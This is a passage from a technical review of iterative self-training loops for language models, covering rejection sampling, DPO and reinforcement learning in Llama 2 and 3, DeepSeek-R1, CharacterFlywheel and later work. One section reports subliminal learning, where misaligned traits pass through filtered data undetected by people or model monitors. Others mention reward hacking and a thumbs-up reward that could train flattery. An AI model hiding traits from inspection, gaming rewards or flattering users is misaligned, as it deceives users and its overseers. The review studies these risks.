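Reading a sample is a good way to find common, visible faults. In the example with flawed responses, 7.7% of the data selected in the first round has the flaw. Someone who reads 50 of these responses at random has a 98% chance of seeing at least one flawed one, and can then fix the scorer before the second round, when quality would drop. Simple statistics can also reveal some problems, such as the growth in response length that Lanchantin and colleagues saw in online DPO.

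Rare flaws are easier to miss. If a flaw affects one selected response in a thousand, a person who reads 500 has a 61% chance of not seeing it, and each round of best-of-8 can make it almost eight times as common. A reader who does see the flaw may not recognise it, because a solution with a correct answer and subtly wrong reasoning can pass both the verifier and a quick reading.

Some faults don't show in any single response. Wei and Zhang found that picture quality didn't decline much during retraining, so an attacked model's pictures of horses and ships would have looked normal. Counting the pictures in each class would have revealed the attack, but only to a developer who knew what users wanted. Removing unusual picks as suspected attacks could also remove a minority's real preferences.

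### Traits that survive filtering

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found a more serious limit to inspecting training data. They prompted a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned the original model on them. The fine-tuned model named owls as its favourite animal much more often, although the data never mentioned owls.

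Harmful behaviour passed between models in the same way. In one experiment, a misaligned model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers and no sign of misalignment. A model trained on these solutions still became misaligned. Neither the researchers nor language models prompted to look for the hidden traits could reliably detect them in the data.

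The effect generally did not occur when the two models came from different base models, which suggests that the signal lies in statistical patterns specific to one model. Cloud and colleagues also prove that, if two models have the same starting parameters, a small enough training step on any output of the first moves the second closer to the first.

The experiments did not involve reward loops. The first model got its trait from a prompt or from fine-tuning, the filters removed visible signs of the trait instead of ranking responses by score, and the process ran only once. They therefore don't show that RAFT or ReST passes on hidden faults. But ReST-EM does something very similar when it fine-tunes the original model on filtered responses from a later version of the same model. If traits can pass through data that looks clean, some faults could survive restarting from the original model.

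Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models with LoRA matrices of different sizes. Transfer was strongest at a medium size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

Their title claims more than these tests can establish. Cloud and colleagues got many of their results on OpenAI models, and Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them. The traits in both studies were also mostly simple, a limit that Nature Asia mentions in its summary of the 2026 version of the subliminal learning paper. On present evidence, hidden transfer is more likely in loops that use LoRA, as ILR did, than in loops that train all the parameters, as RAFT did on LLaMA-7B.

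A test of the trained model can also miss a hidden trait if its prompt differs from the one used in training. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a Qwen model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving version of itself mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 8.9% before training. When they removed the system prompt used in training, the share fell to 12.9%.

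## How do developers use these loops in deployed models?

Developers of deployed models usually combine these methods. They typically use a model's best responses for supervised fine-tuning, add DPO or online reinforcement learning, and repeat some of these steps with the improved model. Most of the evidence comes from developers' own technical reports, which describe a whole pipeline but seldom test it with one step removed. The developers of the leading closed models disclose little about their training, so outsiders don't know how much they rely on such loops.

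### Llama 2: rejection sampling, then PPO

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Annotators kept comparing responses from the latest models and eventually supplied more than a million comparisons. Meta used the new comparisons to train better reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

Until V4, Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, keeping the best of K responses from the latest model, as in RAFT. Meta doesn't give K, though it plots the possible gain for 1 to 100 samples. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated responses. Meta trained the smaller models on the selected responses, so they learned from a stronger model's output rather than their own.

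After V4, Meta ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampling model before sampling again. PPO drew one response per prompt, in batches of 512, for 200 to 400 iterations. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, or about 18 to 37 hours in total.

Up to V3, each version trained only on samples from the version before it, and V3 was worse at writing rhymes than earlier versions. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions and says this fixed the problem, but gives no figures. The best sampling temperature also changed during training, so Meta recommends readjusting it as the rounds progress. For a model that had been through RLHF, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 samples.

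### Llama 3: six rounds with DPO

For the next generation, Meta replaced PPO with DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with these steps:

1. Annotators compare two responses to each prompt, written by two different models, and sometimes edit the better one.
2. Meta trains a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. The best model from the previous round, or the best one for a particular skill, writes 10 to 30 responses to each prompt. The reward model picks one.
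4. Meta fine-tunes the pre-trained model on these responses and other data, much of it also written by models.
5. The fine-tuned model goes through DPO, mainly on the most recent human comparisons.

The reward model selects data for supervised fine-tuning, while people label the pairs for DPO. The responses in these pairs come from the previous round's models, so they are more recent than those in a fixed dataset but not fully on-policy. Meta discarded pairs in which the annotator saw only a slight difference.

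Meta set beta to 0.1 and added a likelihood term on the chosen response to the loss, with a coefficient of 0.2, similar to the one Pang and colleagues used. It also left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss. The same tokens appear in both the chosen and rejected responses, so the loss would push their probability both up and down. When they were included, models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of a response or stopped abruptly.

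Meta also tried PPO, and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. This comparison comes from Meta's own tests and applies to the PPO set-up it had in 2024.

Meta's work on programming with Llama 3 shows how much the loop depends on its scorer. Smaller models improved when they trained on a larger model's code, but the largest, with 405 billion parameters, gained nothing from its own unfiltered code and sometimes got worse. Meta then had the model write tests for its programs, ran the tests, and returned any errors to the model for correction. Meta trained only on dialogues that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction.

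A stricter filter could also hurt performance. Some responses mixed code with explanation and were hard to test automatically, so Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to rate them for correctness and style. When Meta kept only the responses that passed both checks, benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. Meta recovered the loss by revising responses to the hardest prompts until they passed. ReST applies the same threshold to every prompt, so it could also remove too many difficult ones.

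### DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning as a source of data

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a pipeline in which a model trained by reinforcement learning writes the data for supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using only GRPO with 16 responses per question and rules that checked the answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages:

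1. Fine-tune DeepSeek-V3-Base on thousands of readable examples of reasoning.
2. Run GRPO on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. Sample several responses to each prompt from the resulting model, keep the correct ones, and use them for supervised fine-tuning.
4. Run GRPO again, on both reasoning problems and general requests.

The third stage is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. DeepSeek doesn't say how many responses it drew per prompt, but it removed wrong answers and reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 on other tasks, such as writing and translation. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that this stage starts again from DeepSeek-V3-Base. The second-stage model therefore contributes only the text it generated, as in ReST-EM.

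DeepSeek reported test results for the model after every stage, which few developers do. The table also includes GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and Aider-Polyglot (programming tasks in several languages).

| | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Aider-Polyglot | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 12.2% | 24.7% |
| R1, stage 1 | 59.0% | 66.1% | 6.7% | 50.1% |
| R1, stage 2 | 74.0% | 70.7% | 25.6% | 55.8% |
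| R1, stage 3 | 78.1% | 71.2% | 44.8% | 62.1% |
| R1, stage 4 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 87.6% |

After stage 3, the retrained model did at least as well on AIME and GPQA as the model that had written its reasoning examples. Training on selected text therefore transferred most of what the earlier model had learned through reinforcement learning. But the scores don't isolate the effect of selection, because stage 3 also added the 200,000 other examples, to which DeepSeek attributes the gains on Aider-Polyglot and AlpacaEval 2. The scores also don't show whether continuing from the stage 2 model would have worked as well.

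In stage 4, DeepSeek used reward models for general requests only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because training against them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

Lambert calls DeepSeek's account the clearest documentation of how developers train a reasoning model, and adds that the larger Qwen 3 models mirror its recipe. Basic details are still uncertain, such as the number of examples in stage 1, where DeepSeek mentions thousands and Lambert says more than 100,000.

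### CharacterFlywheel: a loop with real users

DeepSeek could check most answers with rules. Meta had no such check for its goal of keeping users engaged with the chat characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters, released between March 2024 and March 2025. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight afterwards.

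Each version went through the same cycle:

1. Collect conversations with the current model, remove private or unsafe material, and choose a varied sample. No character may supply more than 3% of it.
2. Have annotators compare responses, and train reward models on their choices.
3. For each prompt, pick the most suitable of several models, have it write k responses, and keep the one with the highest score if it reaches a threshold.
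4. Fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B on the kept responses and other data, then apply DPO and online reinforcement learning.
5. Compare the new model with the current one in offline tests and then with real users.

Step 3 combines RAFT's choice of the best response with ReST's threshold. Nie and colleagues don't give a value for k. The deployed models had 70 billion parameters, but 405-billion-parameter models also generated responses for the training set. DPO had a minor role as a quick patch for urgent safety or style problems.

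In tests on users, Meta typically gave the new model to a random 10% of traffic and compared that group with another 10% over seven days. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods, such as days, in which a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all. The two need to be read together because depth can rise when less active users leave. If half the users send ten messages each and the other half send two, depth is six. If the second half leave, depth rises to ten, although total activity has fallen.

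The table shows the change in each measure with its approximate 95% margin of error. The last two columns show how often a reward model preferred the new version's responses to the previous version's, on conversations from users and from internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model, users | Reward model, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
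| V9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

In the table, six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, not seven as Nie and colleagues say. Each measure improved in seven versions, but breadth fell in V8 and depth fell in V12. In four of the six versions that improved both, both gains exceeded the margin of error.

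Some of the improvement came from new features rather than better training. V9 introduced image generation on request, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, about as much as V9's total gain. V10's improvement came mainly from a feature that let the model send images without being asked.

V12 is a clear case of over-optimisation in a live product. It had the highest reward-model win rate of any version on user conversations, yet users engaged less deeply. Nie and colleagues afterwards recommended keeping this win rate below 65%, but V11 and V14, two of the most successful versions, exceeded that limit. The gap between the two reward-model columns looks like a better warning sign, as it was 27 points for V12 and at most 11 for any other version. However, a single failure is little evidence for either rule.

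Engagement is only a proxy, because more messages in a week don't show that a user is better off or that the effect will last. Other measures were mixed. The share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8, according to a language-model judge, but V7 scored 50.5% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 68.0% for Meta's general assistant of the same size.

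### Reward models that went out of date

CharacterFlywheel also provides a rare measurement of how quickly a reward model becomes unreliable in production. Nie and colleagues tested four successive reward models on batches of comparisons from September to December 2024. In the static batches, annotators judged the last response in a saved conversation.

| Latest training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
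|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The reward models' accuracy on later batches was mostly between 55% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch above 72%, with little loss on earlier ones. When annotators chatted with the model live, accuracy was lower, at 50% to 55% on later batches and 63% to 67% after retraining.

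A developer who kept using the September reward model would soon have been selecting responses almost at random. Changes in the policy explain only part of the decline, because the users' conversations and the product changed as well. The decline is a reason to retrain regularly, but it doesn't show how quickly a reward model would get worse on a fixed set of prompts.

Disagreement among annotators makes such progress harder to measure. In a separate test, three people labelled each pair. Training on one randomly chosen label per pair raised accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% on other single labels, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three people agreed.

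### What mattered in the reinforcement learning step

Several smaller experiments each tested a single choice in the CharacterFlywheel loop. In one, two reinforcement learning runs started from the same checkpoint but used prompts from different conversations, either the latest model's or those of earlier versions. Users of the model trained on the latest prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth than users of the other model. Each prompt contains the conversation so far, including the model's own replies, so old prompts train the policy to continue conversations it would no longer have. In another experiment, replacing online DPO with GRPO raised engagement breadth by 1.5%.

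Nie and colleagues also wanted to focus on prompts the model handled badly. When they chose the prompts with the lowest average reward, role-playing and romantic conversations were overrepresented by a factor of four, because long conversations got lower scores regardless of quality. They instead chose prompts whose responses varied most in score, which avoids comparing scores across prompts.

The developers also tried using users' behaviour as a reward, but users often gave a thumbs-up while saying goodbye, when the model tends to be flattering. Training the policy to maximize predicted thumbs-ups could therefore make it flatter users. They used these predictions only as extra scores for ranking responses in step 3, where the scores can only affect the choice among responses the models already write.

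A policy can pick up unwanted habits from its prompts as well as from a faulty reward model. When Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, the average number in the policy's responses still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The policy was imitating earlier turns in the conversations, so the team also began cleaning the prompts.

### Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0: fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning

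Tencent used a pipeline similar to DeepSeek's for *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model that interprets images and plans actions for robots. A first stage of GRPO, with 16 responses per question, taught the model to reason about tasks such as locating objects and predicting movements. The trained model then wrote four responses to each question in a large dataset, and Tencent filtered them in three ways:

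- The answer had to score above a threshold set for that type of task.
- A language model checked that the reasoning was coherent and fitted the image.
- Tencent favoured questions on which the retained responses agreed on the answer.

About one million examples remained. Tencent fine-tuned the pre-trained checkpoint on them and other data, because further training the reinforcement learning model would have preserved its narrow range of responses. Tencent ran this cycle once.

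Four samples are enough when the model is good at the task. If it solves a question half the time, the chance of at least one correct response in four is 94%, but this drops to 34% if it solves the question one time in ten. Favouring responses that agree with each other removes lucky guesses, but also makes difficult questions even rarer in the training data.

The second stage of GRPO trained two copies of the new model. One specialised in tasks with graded scores, such as pointing at an object, and the other in tasks with right or wrong answers. Tencent then merged their parameters into the final model, which averaged 65.6 over 38 benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for Qwen3.6-A3B, a model of similar size. The difference reflects everything from the training data to the merging, so it doesn't show what the fine-tuning in the middle contributed.

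Llama 2, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and CharacterFlywheel also start supervised fine-tuning from an earlier checkpoint, whereas RAFT and the original ReST continue from the last policy. This shared choice suggests that restarting works well in practice, but the direct evidence comes from small comparisons such as the one by Singh and colleagues.

### Keeping the good steps of failed attempts

A software agent may take dozens of steps to fix a program, so discarding every failed attempt wastes a lot of useful work. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) started from a dataset in which 61% of attempts failed. They had Claude 4 Sonnet label each step of 5,000 failed attempts and removed the harmful steps from the training loss. They kept these steps in the text the model reads so that the model could learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them.

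They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, running each test seven times.

| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 7.0% |
| 5,000 successful attempts | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts | 28.5% |
| The same, without the harmful steps in failed attempts | 32.2% |
| The same, without the harmful steps in any attempt | 29.4% |

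Adding failed attempts to the training data lowered the score, but adding them with the harmful steps removed raised it by 1.3 points over training on successful attempts alone (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). The model solved 45.8% of problems at least once in seven tries with or without these filtered attempts, so it became more reliable without solving a wider range of problems.

The last row shows the harm done by mistaken labels. In a check against human labels, the critic found only 28% of the harmful steps, and 40% of the steps it labeled harmful were not. Applying the critic to successful attempts probably removed useful steps. The attempts also came from other models, and the process ran only once, so the method is a better way to filter one model's attempts for training another, but it has not yet been tested for self-improvement.

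*WEFT* (2026) saves partial work differently, by checking each task in a sequence as the agent finishes it. If a task fails, the system restores the state from before that task and retries only that task. Suppose an agent has to complete five tasks and succeeds at each 80% of the time. It will complete all five 33% of the time without retries, and 82% of the time with one retry allowed per task.

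### Practice in late 2026

Rejection sampling and online reinforcement learning still appear together in recent reports. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as a common recipe for open-weight reasoning models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that the most capable open models often repeat the two stages, with each stage supplying data for the next. It recommends a single pass for developers with small budgets.

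*Zephyrus-R1* (2026) trains agents to answer questions about the weather, using rejection-sampling fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both in sequence. It keeps at most two successful attempts per question, preferring those with fewer errors and fewer turns. The cap serves the same purpose as the one in ReST-EM. The base model with 27 billion parameters produced usable attempts 55.0% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the one with 4 billion.

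Many current pipelines train a model on responses from a stronger one. *Marathoner* (2026) had Kimi K3 attempt long computer tasks, then fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on the 40,820 successful attempts. The selection step is the same as in RAFT, but there is no loop because Qwen3.5-9B never generates its own training data.

DPO is also still used, though often as a short stage. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model released in November, describes a long period of learning from a stronger model, then a short DPO run, and finally reinforcement learning alternating with brief supervised fine-tuning. CharacterFlywheel gave DPO a similarly limited role, and both pipelines use online reinforcement learning after it.
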